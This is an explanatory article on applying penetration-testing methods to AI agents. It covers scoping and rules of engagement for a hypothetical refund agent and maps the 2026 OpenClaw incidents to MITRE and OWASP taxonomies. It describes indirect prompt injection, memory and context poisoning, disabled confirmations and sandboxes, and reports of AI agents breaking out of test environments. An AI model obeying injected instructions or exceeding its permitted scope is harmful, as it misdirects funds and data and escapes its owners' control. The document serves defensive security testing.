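# Penetration testing of AI agents: what the method finds and what it misses

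## What a penetration test is, and how an AI agent differs from its usual target

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a computer system that ends in a report of the weaknesses the testers found. Companies and governments commission these tests so they can fix the weaknesses before criminals use them. The usual target is a network, a website or an application. Organisations now also use AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that lets the model read or change something outside itself, such as an email account or a database. An agent that can open customer records and move money is an obvious target, so its owner has the same reason to test it as to test a website. But the same methods may not find its weaknesses, because testers developed them on software that behaves rather differently.

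### Scans, red teams and audits

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-115, defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. The attacks often run against live systems and data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, gives much the same definition but calls the test a method for "gaining assurance". A test can give only partial assurance because, as Scarfone and colleagues point out, testers have limited time and tend to avoid techniques that might break something, while attackers face neither constraint. A clean report means only that these testers did not get in with the time and techniques they used.

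A vulnerability scan costs less than a penetration test and is shallower. A program probes a system, compares the responses with the signatures of known flaws, and reports flaws that may exist. A penetration tester then exploits a flaw, which proves that it is real and shows what an intruder could reach through it. This extra step matters because scanners both overestimate and underestimate risk. In an example from Scarfone and colleagues, a scanner rates a file server as a moderate risk because it would send passwords unencrypted, although the server is open to the public and uses no passwords. A scanner may also rate several flaws as low risk individually, even though an attacker could combine them to do serious damage. Most penetration tests include a search for such combinations.

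A red team exercise targets a whole organisation, including the staff who ought to notice an intruder. NIST's glossary describes it as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions. A red team that gets in through one weakness has little reason to catalogue the others. The distinction from penetration testing is not sharp, since Scarfone and colleagues include the defenders' ability to detect an attack among the things a penetration test can measure. AI researchers use the term "red teaming" more loosely. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses it for devising new attacks on a model in a simulated office.

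An audit starts from a list of criteria. NIST's glossary defines it as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far the criteria are fulfilled. An organisation can audit itself, but in a third-party audit, a body independent of both the developer and the deployer judges the evidence. An auditor may accept a penetration test report as evidence, but an audit and a penetration test can easily reach different conclusions, because a company can satisfy every criterion and still have a vulnerability that none of them covers.

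### How testers organise the work

Practitioners wrote *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) to cover a test from the first conversation with the client to the final report. It has seven phases:

1. *Pre-engagement Interactions*: agree with the client on what to test, when to start and stop, and whose permission the test needs.
2. *Intelligence Gathering*: collect information about the target, both from public sources and by probing it directly.
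3. *Threat Modeling*: work out which assets are worth attacking, who would attack them and what those attackers are capable of.
4. *Vulnerability Analysis*: look for flaws an attacker could use, from a misconfigured service to an insecure design.
5. *Exploitation*: use the flaws to get past security restrictions and gain access.
6. *Post Exploitation*: establish what the access is worth, meaning what data the compromised machine holds and what else an intruder could reach from it.
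7. *Reporting*: write a summary for managers and a technical account for the people who will make the repairs.

Testers report each weakness as a finding, with evidence and a severity rating, often a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

Testers also use references other than PTES, for different purposes. SP 800-115, by Scarfone and colleagues, describes a process with four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. It treats the loop between attack and discovery as central to the method. A successful attack rarely gives the tester full control at once. More often it gives a foothold from which the tester can see machines that were invisible from outside, so the tester returns to discovery.

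The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security professionals and volunteers, publishes test cases for web applications and web services in its *Web Security Testing Guide*. Version 4.2 organizes them under numbered headings. The first task under information gathering, for example, is to find out what search engines already hold about the target. A tester who works through the list has a record of what was tried, and a second tester can repeat the same tests. Both benefits depend on someone having thought of the right cases in advance.

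MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* that it sorts what real intruders have done into tactics (an attacker's short-term goals) and techniques (the means of reaching them). It grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's own network, in which one MITRE team imitated known attackers while another tried to catch them. The first public release, in 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics.

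Strom and colleagues warn readers not to treat the catalogue as a checklist, partly because many of the actions in it are usually innocent. For example, an administrator repairing a connection and an intruder exploring a network he has broken into may both run ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings, and only the context distinguishes them. This difficulty comes up constantly with agents, because they are meant to read mail, copy data and send messages.

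### How an agent works

Later sections return to the following invented example. An online shop runs a refund agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, pays refunds of up to $200, sends replies and keeps notes between sessions. The shop rents the agent's language model from a provider, sending text to the provider's computers and receiving text back. The agent deployment, meaning the agent as the shop uses it, consists of this model and the instructions, tools, permissions, memory and data the shop has connected to it.

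Suppose a customer writes to complain about a broken kettle. The agent handles the email like this:

1. The shop's developers have already written instructions in ordinary English. These cover who qualifies for a refund, how to address customers and when to pass a case to a human.
2. A program joins the instructions, a description of the available tools, the notes from earlier sessions and the new email into one long text, and sends it to the model.
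3. The model generates more text. This may be a reply to the customer, or it may be a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to look up, say, the customer's last order.
4. The model cannot look anything up by itself. The shop's program picks out the request and runs the lookup. Ordinary code can enforce a limit here, for instance by refusing any payment above $200 whatever the model has written.
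5. The program adds the result to the text and sends the whole of it back to the model, which generates the next step: perhaps a payment, then an email to the customer. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no further tool call.
6. Before the session closes, the agent may save a note, such as that this customer has now reported two broken items. The program will put that note into the input next time. This is the agent's memory; the rented model itself retains nothing from one session to the next.

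The security problem starts when the program combines the developer's trusted instructions with other data for the task in a single input, which CAISI says the design of current agents generally requires. The program can mark where the instructions stop and the email starts, and developers can train the model to give their instructions more weight. But that training produces only a tendency, and no mechanism inside the model prevents it from following an instruction in the email.

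A dishonest customer might add a line to the kettle complaint in white text on a white background, claiming that management has approved a $200 refund for this address on every order and telling the agent to record the approval in its notes. Staff who glance at the email will not see the line, but the model receives it like any other text. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads and meant to make it serve the attacker. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, the result is called agent hijacking. In this example, the note could easily cost the shop more than the refund itself, because it would be in the agent's input at the start of the next session, among its own records.

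CAISI calls hijacking the latest form of an old security problem. Scarfone and colleagues describe an earlier form, in which a web application places whatever a user types into a database query. A user who types database commands instead of a name can make the database run them, an attack called SQL injection. In both attacks, the software treats data as instructions. A web developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. The refund agent has no equivalent defence. It has to interpret the email to do its job, and honest emails also contain requests the agent should act on, such as "please refund the card I paid with". A filter that removed every instruction from incoming mail would remove these requests too.

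Unlike most software, agents are also nondeterministic, so the same input can lead to different behaviour on different runs. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it usually picks among them partly at random. CAISI notes that a user who gives an agent exactly the same task twice may get different results. The loop can magnify a small difference. If the refund agent happens to look up the order before it answers, its next input contains the order details, but if it answers first, it may apologise for a kettle that the customer never bought. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an attack that works on one run in ten will probably fail for a tester who tries it once.

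### Five assumptions about the target

Penetration testing relies on assumptions that testers seldom had to state because ordinary software mostly satisfied them. Five of these assumptions look doubtful for an AI agent, and the cases below test each one.

Under PTES, the tester sets the boundary of the target before the attack begins by identifying every system to be tested, usually by network address and domain name, and checking that the client owns it. If a supplier hosts part of the system, the tester also needs the supplier's permission, because the client cannot give it. A list of addresses would describe the refund agent badly, because its most important component runs on a provider's computers and its behaviour depends on emails that anyone can send.

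A penetration test assumes that the target stays the same during the test and for some time afterwards. Scarfone and colleagues suggested that one penetration test a year may be sufficient, given the cost, with lighter scans in between. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (updated 2024) is stricter and recommends regular assessment, especially during major changes to the code. Either schedule works only if the owner knows when the system has changed. The shop's provider might update the model without any change to the shop's own code, and the agent's notes change with every session, including the tester's. PTES requires testers to document their modifications and reverse them where possible. For the refund agent, that would mean restoring a copy of the notes saved before the test.

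In ordinary penetration testing, a flaw can usually be reproduced. An exploit may work only on a specific version of its target. PTES gives the example of one written for one update of Windows XP that needs modification before it will work on the next. But once the versions match, the exploit should work repeatedly, and the client's engineers can watch it work. There are exceptions, such as race conditions, where an attack succeeds only if it arrives at the right moment. With an agent, such inconsistency may be the normal case, and a finding that an attack worked once is hard to rank against other findings or to hand to an engineer.

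In a conventional penetration test, the tester can check a fix by repeating the attack, and PTES allows for this within an agreed period after the final report. If the attack now fails, the client has good reason to think the repair worked. A failed retest is weaker evidence when the target is an AI agent. Suppose the shop adds a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to ignore any approval that arrives by email, and the white-text attack then fails. The new sentence may have solved the problem, but the attack may also have failed by chance, or the sentence may block this wording of the attack and not others.

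Penetration testing assumes that harm needs an attacker. The threat model in PTES has two main elements, assets and attackers, and everything the tester does later imitates somebody with a motive. The standard mentions that employees are often involved in accidental data loss, but it lists them as threat agents alongside competitors and organised crime. The refund agent could cause harm without an attacker, by misreading the shop's policy and paying $200 to every customer who honestly mentions a late parcel. A tester who spent the whole engagement attacking the agent might never see this happen.

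## Setting scope and rules of engagement: the PTES questions applied to a refund agent

Before an attack begins, the tester and the client agree in writing on the scope and the rules of engagement. The scope lists what the tester may attack and what is off limits. The rules of engagement set out how the tester may attack, when the attack has to stop and whom to call if something goes wrong. PTES covers both in its first phase but advises discussing them in separate meetings because people easily confuse them. The rules of engagement also authorise the tester to do things that the organisation's own policies usually prohibit, as Scarfone and colleagues explain. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a contract template from the US government's purchasing agency, still lists their 2008 guide as a reference.

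Suppose the online shop hires a security firm to attack its refund agent, and the two sides go through the PTES questions. The questions about people and paperwork mostly still apply, but the ones about machines need new answers. The standard gives almost no guidance on what to do if the target itself leaves the agreed scope.

### Address ranges and domains

Network addresses define the scope of a conventional test and often determine its price. PTES gives the example of a customer who pays $100,000 for tests of 100 addresses, and warns that the same $1,000 per address would be far too little for one business-critical application, which may have only one address but take much longer to test. The refund agent is an extreme case, since its only public address may be a mailbox.

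This item therefore needs a new form. The scope should list the agent's tools and their permissions, the data it reads and the places where it keeps memory. The security practitioner Devansh, in *AI pentest scoping playbook*, also asks for the owner, version and deployment environment of every component, and expects the document to run to 10 to 20 pages. A much shorter version for the refund agent might look like this:

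| Component | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Customer inbox (data source) | Emails from the testers' registered addresses, including hidden text and attachments | Real customers' emails |
| Order lookup (tool, read-only) | Attempts by one invented customer to see another's orders | Real customers' records |
| Refunds (tool, up to $200) | Attempts to obtain refunds to test cards | Payments to any other card |
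| Replies (tool) | Attempts to change the recipient or content of a reply | Mail to any address outside the test |
| Notes between sessions (memory) | False notes planted in a copy | Changes to the live notes |
| Developers' instructions | Attempts to extract or override them | Publication of the text |
| Language model (rented) | Attacks that reach it through the agent | Attacks on the provider's computers |

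The permissions in such a list should come from the accounts the tools use. The shop's developers may describe the order lookup as read-only even though its database account can also change orders. If the scope repeats their description, nobody may think to check.

Testers working from a list of components may also examine them one at a time. *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that this misses failures in how the components interact. It lists scenarios that testers need to add by hand: manipulated tool parameters, memory poisoned through a tool's output, injected instructions that pass from one agent to another, and ways around human approval. The same page promotes Amazon's automated testing product, so its admission that the product needs these additions is fairly credible. For the refund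 agent, the last scenario means testing whether an email can persuade the agent not to pass a suspicious case to a human.

Scarfone and colleagues also recommend an exclusion list, which might include a payroll database that is too important to risk in a particular kind of test. Such a list is useful for agents too, but it has to name actions as well as systems. The refund agent's test can include the payment service but should exclude payments to real customers' cards.

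### Start and end dates

PTES calls for fixed dates mainly for commercial reasons, since a client may otherwise keep asking for extra work, particularly retests, without paying for it. A test of a refund agent can have fixed dates too, but they no longer establish which version of the agent the firm tested. Scarfone and colleagues advise against testing during system upgrades or security changes. The shop can postpone its own upgrades, but it may not control the model provider's. If the provider updates the model on the third day of a five-day test, the findings from the first and last days concern different targets.

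The scope should therefore record the exact model version and the dates of the developers' instructions and the tool descriptions. If the provider lets customers stay on one version, the shop should do so until the test ends. Scarfone and colleagues recommend logging the time, tool and command for every test. For an agent, the log also needs the model version and the state of the notes at the start of each run. PTES suggests adding 20% to the estimated time for interruptions. On top of that, the timetable must allow for repeated runs of each attack, and the parties should agree on the number of runs in advance.

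The effects of a test may last past its end date. If the white-text attack works, the false approval will still be in the agent's notes after the testers have left. The rules-of-engagement template by Scarfone and colleagues covers a simpler version of this problem by requiring the parties to agree whether testers may create or modify files, and what happens to those files afterwards.

A false note is harder to remove than a file. The agent may have copied it into a summary or relied on it when writing a note about a different customer, and deleting the original would not correct either one. Restoring a saved copy of all the notes is safer, but on a live system this also erases what the agent recorded about real customers during the test. The cleanest arrangement is probably a separate set of notes for the test, which the shop deletes at the end. Devansh would require the destruction of all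 test data, but the shop can destroy only the data it holds, and the model provider may keep its own record of the conversations. The parties should check the provider's retention terms before putting anything confidential in a test email.

### The model provider

The rule that a client cannot give permission on behalf of its suppliers also applies to tests of agents. For cloud services, PTES also calls for a direct security contact at the supplier, because several customers' data may be stored on the same hardware and a flaw found in one customer's test may affect the others. A flaw in a rented model could likewise affect every business that rents it.

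It is less clear what the shop needs permission for. The testers send emails to the shop, and the shop's program passes the text to the provider as it would any other email. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), from Schellman, a firm that sells such tests, divides responsibility for security between the provider and the customer. The provider secures its own network and the interface through which customers reach the model. The customer protects its access keys, controls what its application does with the model's output, and monitors usage. Agent hijacking involves both parties, because the model's tendency to follow an instruction in an email comes from the provider, while the tool that pays the refund belongs to the shop.

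Providers' published policies don't settle the matter. Johnson (2026) reported in January, in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, that OpenAI and Anthropic kept fairly tight control of outside security research. OpenAI chose members of its red-teaming network by application and commissioned their work itself, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. It had a separate application programme for research on subjects such as safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy covered research done solely to identify a reportable vulnerability. Researchers could do only the minimum needed to prove the flaw existed, and could not extract or delete data. They also could not tell a third party or the public about the flaw without notice from the company.

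Neither arrangement fits a firm that the shop has hired, because its testers don't work for the provider and their job is to report to the shop. Read literally, the policy would make the shop a third party, so testers who found a flaw in an Anthropic model would have to wait for notice from Anthropic before telling the shop. This would probably cause little trouble, since Anthropic says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing, but the contract should allow for the delay.

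Providers have differed in how far they protect researchers who test their models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reported in 2024 that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks through its interface but did not explicitly promise legal protection, and OpenAI had extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection, and companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service or by suspending researchers.

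If the testers send hundreds of malicious emails through the account that the live agent uses, the provider's abuse team may suspend the account, which would stop every customer's refund. The shop should ask for a separate test account and the provider's written consent, and attach the provider's policy as of the consent date to the contract.

### Pretexts and denial of service

Social engineering means deceiving people to get information or access. Because some deceptions are unacceptable in a workplace, PTES requires the client to approve each pretext, or cover story, in writing before the test. Social engineering is optional in a conventional test, but a false story in an email is the main way to attack the refund agent. The testers will rewrite that story constantly as they see how the agent responds, so approving each version beforehand is impractical. The shop can instead approve types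 of story, such as a false claim of management approval, and prohibit others, such as impersonating the police or a named customer.

The agent passes difficult cases to a human, so the shop's staff may also receive these stories. An employee could then undergo a social engineering test that nobody approved. The shop can avoid this by giving those employees the list of test addresses. Labelling the emails as a test would be a mistake, because the model would read the label too.

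Denial-of-service testing checks whether an attacker can overload a system until it stops working. PTES recommends doing this on an identical system away from live operations. An attack on an agent can also run up a large bill without crashing anything, because the shop pays the provider for the text the model processes. An email might do this by sending the agent into a long loop of order lookups. Schellman warns customers to monitor their usage for this reason.

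The limit should therefore cover spending as well as traffic. If an ordinary run costs 10 cents, trying 40 attacks 50 times each takes 2,000 runs and should cost $200. But if one run in ten starts a loop that costs $20, the loops alone cost $4,000. The shop should set the spending cap in the provider's account settings or in its own program, because a tester may not see the charges until later. It also needs a cap on total refunds, because the $200 refund limit applies to each payment and 100 payments could still total $20,000.

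### Contacts and permission

The PTES guidance on lines of communication and emergency contacts applies to the refund agent almost unchanged. PTES recommends short daily meetings, encrypted messages and a contact list with two round-the-clock ways of reaching each person. For the refund agent, the list should also include someone with the authority and technical access to switch the agent off, someone who can stop a payment, and the provider's security contact. Scarfone and colleagues also want the rules to cover what happens if the testers come across a real intruder. Here, a sign of one could be an instruction planted in the agent's notes that none of the testers wrote.

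Permission to test an agent takes the same form as before, but it needs more signatures and a different liability clause. The PTES version states the scope, warns that the test may make systems unstable, and protects the tester from liability for crashes. Scarfone and colleagues instead suggest that outside testers accept some responsibility for damage. Under either approach, a clause about crashes doesn't settle who pays if the agent refunds $200 to a stranger during the test.

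Signed permission protects testers only from the people who signed it. In the United States, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which connects organisations with outside security researchers, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The doubt seems greatest for problems that aren't security flaws in the usual sense. Hijacking the refund agent to take money looks like ordinary security research, but studying whether the agent treats some customers worse than others might not count. The policy covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

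HackerOne has tried to fill the gap with a safe harbour, an organisation's public promise not to take legal action against researchers who meet certain conditions. HackerOne (2026) announced a version for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers against third-party claims. It covers unintended outputs and ways around safety measures as well as security flaws. But Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reported that it applies only to systems the adopting company owns or controls, and HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page adds that adopting it does not change a programme's scope. The shop could use the safe harbour to protect people who attack its instructions and tools, but not to authorise an attack on the rented model.

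New legislation may not help much. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, examined ten US state bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help, which includes using a model to write malicious emails for a test. A Michigan bill would make large developers plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". A cautious developer might respond by refusing to write such emails even for legitimate testers.

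### When the agent leaves the scope

The hardest problem is that nobody can guarantee the agent will stay in scope, even if the testers do. Suppose a tester, posing as an invented customer, asks the agent to forward another invented customer's order history. The agent might refuse or comply, and either would be a useful result. But even though the tester has followed every rule, the agent might instead find a real customer with a similar name and email her to ask for consent, or decide that she is owed a refund and pay her real money.

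Conventional testing has side effects too, and Scarfone and colleagues ask for a plan in case a test procedure harms the network. Testing an agent can have a much wider range of side effects. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that carry out attacks. Testers can list everything a traditional tool might do and limit its effects through its settings, but they can't do either with an agent that chooses its own next step. The same reasoning applies when the agent is the target.

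AI systems under test have already breached numerous outside websites, including the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Australian healthcare site, according to McKinney and Python (2026) in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. The developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because they had not monitored the systems properly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. These developers were testing their own models, and a refund agent with a handful of tools has far fewer ways to cause trouble. But McKinney and Python argue that long-established precautions would have prevented the breaches, and a shop can apply the same precautions.

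The safest remedy is to let testers freely attack a copy of the whole system, with its own mailbox, invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. But a copy never matches the live system exactly, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that such differences cause testers to miss vulnerabilities. An agent adds differences that are easy to overlook. After a year of work, the live refund agent has thousands of notes, some wrong or contradictory, which form part of its input. A copy with no notes might resist an attack that succeeds against the live agent. Copying the real notes would solve this but would give the testers customers' personal data, so somebody would first have to replace the names and addresses without making the notes unrealistically tidy.

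Using fake accounts on the live system makes the test more realistic. The testers use invented customers, test cards and mailboxes they control, while the agent runs with its usual instructions and tools. Two invented customers are enough to show that one can obtain the other's orders. PTES recommends the same restraint with ordinary databases, where a tester can demonstrate access without taking the data. However, fake accounts limit only what the testers put in. They are a weak safeguard on their own because the agent can still choose a real customer's record or card.

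Limits enforced outside the model are much stronger. The shop's code can block every email to an address that isn't on the test list and every payment to a card that isn't a test card. How realistic the test remains depends on what the code sends back. If it returns an error, the agent may change course, and the testers won't see what it would have done next. If it returns a false confirmation, the agent will probably carry on, at least until it looks for the payment and can't find it. In the report, the testers have to count a blocked action, such as a payment to a stranger, as a successful attack if the shop will remove the block after the test. If the block is permanent, it is one of the shop's defences, and the attack failed.

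The fourth remedy is live observers, and *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example. In this study the AI agents were the testers. They attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines, and the researchers compared their results with those of ten human professionals. A member of the research team watched each agent throughout its session, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The researchers defined out-of-scope activity as any interaction with a system outside the approved list, including suppliers' systems. They defined unsafe activity separately, to include service outages, permanent data loss, account lockouts and phishing. An observer could end a session by stopping the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection.

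Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity. That is encouraging, but they tested only a few agents, in runs of 16 hours at most. The supervision also made the test less realistic, because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked. The study therefore can't show how far the agents would have got against those defences.

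An observer would probably be less useful for the refund agent than for a long network scan, because the agent can pay a refund in a second or two, which leaves little time to intervene. The shop could require a human to approve each payment, but the firm would then be testing the agent and the human together. Observers are better suited to problems that develop gradually, such as a growing bill or a strange pattern in the notes.

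A sensible plan would be to run the first and most destructive attacks on the copy, then repeat the successful ones on the live system with fake accounts, external limits and an observer who can switch the agent off. The report should state which system each finding came from, because an attack that worked only on the copy may depend on a difference between the two.

### A sample clause

For the live part of the test, the rules of engagement might include the following clause. The figures are only examples.

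> The Tester may attack the refund agent only by email, from the addresses in Annex A. Annex B records the model version, instructions and tools under test. If any of these change, the Tester pauses until the parties agree which attacks to repeat. These rules also cover the agent's actions. An email to an address outside Annex A, or a payment to a card outside Annex C, is out of scope even if the Tester did not ask for it. Before the test, the Client installs controls outside the model that block such emails and payments. The Tester reports every blocked action and states whether the control will remain after the test. If an out-of-scope action gets past the controls, or model charges reach $500 in one day, the Tester stops and telephones the Client's duty engineer, who can switch off the agent. Testing resumes only with the Client's written consent. The Client bears the cost of any payment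 the agent makes while the Tester is following these rules. During the test, the agent uses a separate copy of its notes. The Client deletes this copy within one working day of the end date and confirms that no test note has reached the live system. Testing begins only after the Client has obtained the model provider's written consent. The Tester does not attack the provider's systems.

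## Classifying threats: the OpenClaw incidents in ATT&CK, ATLAS and OWASP's agent list

Once the rules of engagement are signed, the testers choose which attacks to try. Most work from a threat taxonomy, an organised list of attack types or risks, because it includes attacks they would not have thought of. The usual list for ordinary networks is MITRE ATT&CK. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems with the same structure. In December 2025, OWASP published a list of ten risks for AI agents.

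A series of attacks on an agent called OpenClaw in early 2026 is a good test of ATT&CK, ATLAS and OWASP's agent list. Some of the attacks relied on ordinary software flaws, and others needed none. MITRE had mapped four of them to ATLAS by 9 February, about two weeks after the earliest.

### The four OpenClaw cases

OpenClaw, originally ClawdBot, is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Owners can extend it with skills, which are add-ons that other people write and share. An attacker who compromises OpenClaw could do far more damage than one who compromises the refund agent. MITRE (2026) found that a single agent could have full access to the computer's files, its stored credentials and the network, with no approval step.

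The earliest case, from 25 January, hardly involved the model. A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of MITRE's case records, lists the researcher as Jamieson O'Reilly. The agent's configuration file contained credentials for other services its owner had connected. The agent also carried out requests that O'Reilly typed into the chat window. This gave O'Reilly full administrative control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

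A day later, researchers demonstrated an attack through ClawdHub, a public registry of skills. They hid a malicious prompt in a skill, which let them run code of their choice on the computer of anyone who ran the skill. They also exploited flaws in the registry's API to make the skill look trustworthy. According to MITRE, the skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

The 1 February case needed only one click on a malicious link. The linked page used cross-site request forgery, which makes a visitor's browser send commands to another program, here OpenClaw's gateway. The commands switched off the confirmations that OpenClaw normally requests from its owner. They then turned off the sandbox so that the agent ran commands directly on the computer, a step that PromptRiskDB lists under Privilege Escalation. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2026-25253.

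The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated the last attack, dated 3 February. It began with an indirect prompt injection in a web page. The hidden text imitated the control markers that OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input, and the model responded by calling a tool that can run any command. The command added the attacker's instructions to a file named HEARTBEAT.md, whose contents go into the agent's later prompts. According to HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants Like OpenClaw*, the agent then silently waited for commands from the attacker's server. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, reported a similar demonstration by researchers at Zenity, another security company, and stressed that it exploited no software flaw. PromptRiskDB links no CVE to HiddenLayer's attack, so a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities would not flag it.

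### The techniques MITRE found most often

MITRE broke each attack into steps and assigned every step a tactic and a technique. In PromptRiskDB, HiddenLayer's attack has 18 steps and uses 17 different techniques. Five of the steps come under Resource Development, which covers the attacker's preparations. MITRE then combined the four sequences into one graph and looked for techniques that several paths shared. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these techniques chokepoints, because defending against one should block more than one attack.

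The most common techniques were prompt injection (both direct, where the attacker addresses the agent, and indirect), the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. An attacker can combine them by injecting an instruction that the agent acts on and using a changed setting to remove a safeguard or preserve access. A tester could plan an attack on the refund agent the same way, with an email, a refund and a false note.

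The graph is weak evidence of what criminals do, though, because researchers produced all four of the cases it rests on. Researchers have good reasons to publish new or striking attacks, while criminals may be content with ordinary ones. The chokepoints are also not yet much help to defenders. Changing the agent's configuration is one of the most common techniques, but MITRE lists its mitigations as "Still Under Investigation".

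MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but does not mark them in its table. At least five techniques in the table were already in ATLAS in autumn 2025, including poisoning an agent's context and stealing credentials from its configuration. MITRE also states that researchers or attackers had already used all the techniques elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with "unique". Presumably the seven were new to ATLAS.

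### One attack under three schemes

HiddenLayer's attack shows how much the choice of list affects what ends up in a test report. The table divides the attack into four stages. The ATT&CK column gives the nearest technique and the OWASP column gives the nearest risk category, but neither is an official mapping.

| Stage | ATT&CK | ATLAS | OWASP agent list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a web page enters the model's input | Drive-by Compromise (loose fit) | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Agent Goal Hijack |
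| The model calls a tool that runs the attacker's script | Command and Scripting Interpreter | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Tool Misuse, or Unexpected Code Execution |
| The script adds instructions to later prompts | Scheduled Task/Job (loose fit) | AI Agent Context Poisoning, or Modify AI Agent Configuration | Memory & Context Poisoning |
| The agent takes orders from the attacker's server | Application Layer Protocol | Use of an AI agent for command and control (AML.T0108) | None that clearly fits |

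ATT&CK describes the later stages quite well. A company that already watches for unexpected commands and strange network traffic could catch this attack without knowing anything about language models. But a report written only in ATT&CK's terms would leave out the cause. Engineers would learn from it that a script ran, but not that they need to fix how the agent handles text from web pages.

The one-click attack is much easier to classify. ATT&CK lists techniques covering the malicious link, the disabled safeguards and the escape from the container, and MITRE's ATLAS table for OpenClaw uses some of the same names. A conventional web tester would recognise most of the attack.

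ATLAS gives the most precise account of HiddenLayer's attack because it has names for the stages that involve the model. ATLAS began in 2020, when the typical target was a classifier such as a malware detector. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* argues that ATLAS is worth having because of two tactics that ATT&CK lacks, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model. Neither tactic appears in MITRE's table of OpenClaw techniques. For agents, the useful additions are the techniques ATLAS adds under the tactics it shares with ATT&CK, because an attacker who can get OpenClaw to read a web page doesn't need to copy its model.

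The two catalogues have also started to diverge. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS release 2026.07 still has Defense Evasion and links it to the old ATT&CK identifier, which now belongs to Stealth (Hermes Codex, *CTI Analysis*, 2026). Switching off OpenClaw's confirmations impairs a defence, but the ATLAS link leads to Stealth rather than Defense Impairment.

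### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP's agent list is much shorter than ATT&CK or ATLAS and describes what can go wrong with an agent, whether or not an attacker is involved. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, connects the list to OWASP's earlier one for applications built on language models, whose 2025 edition puts prompt injection first, and to AIVSS, OWASP's draft system for scoring severity.

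The next table shows how each category applies to the refund agent and gives the nearest technique in ATT&CK version 19 or test in version 4.2 of the *Web Security Testing Guide* (WSTG). The matches are again approximate.

| OWASP category | What it might mean for the refund agent | Nearest ATT&CK technique or web test |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An email makes the agent work for the sender | **No counterpart** |
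| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent pays one customer 100 refunds, each within the $200 limit | WSTG: limits on how often a user can use a function (partial) |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent uses its database account to change orders it should only read | ATT&CK: Valid Accounts; WSTG: privilege escalation |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool from an outside supplier contains hidden instructions | ATT&CK: Supply Chain Compromise |
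| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The shop adds a tool that runs code, and an email gets a command into it | ATT&CK: Command and Scripting Interpreter; WSTG: command injection |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A false approval stays in the notes | WSTG: stored cross-site scripting (partial) |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message from the warehouse's agent confirms a return that never arrived | ATT&CK: Adversary-in-the-Middle |
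| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong stock figure sets off refunds, reorders and apologies in several systems | **No counterpart** |
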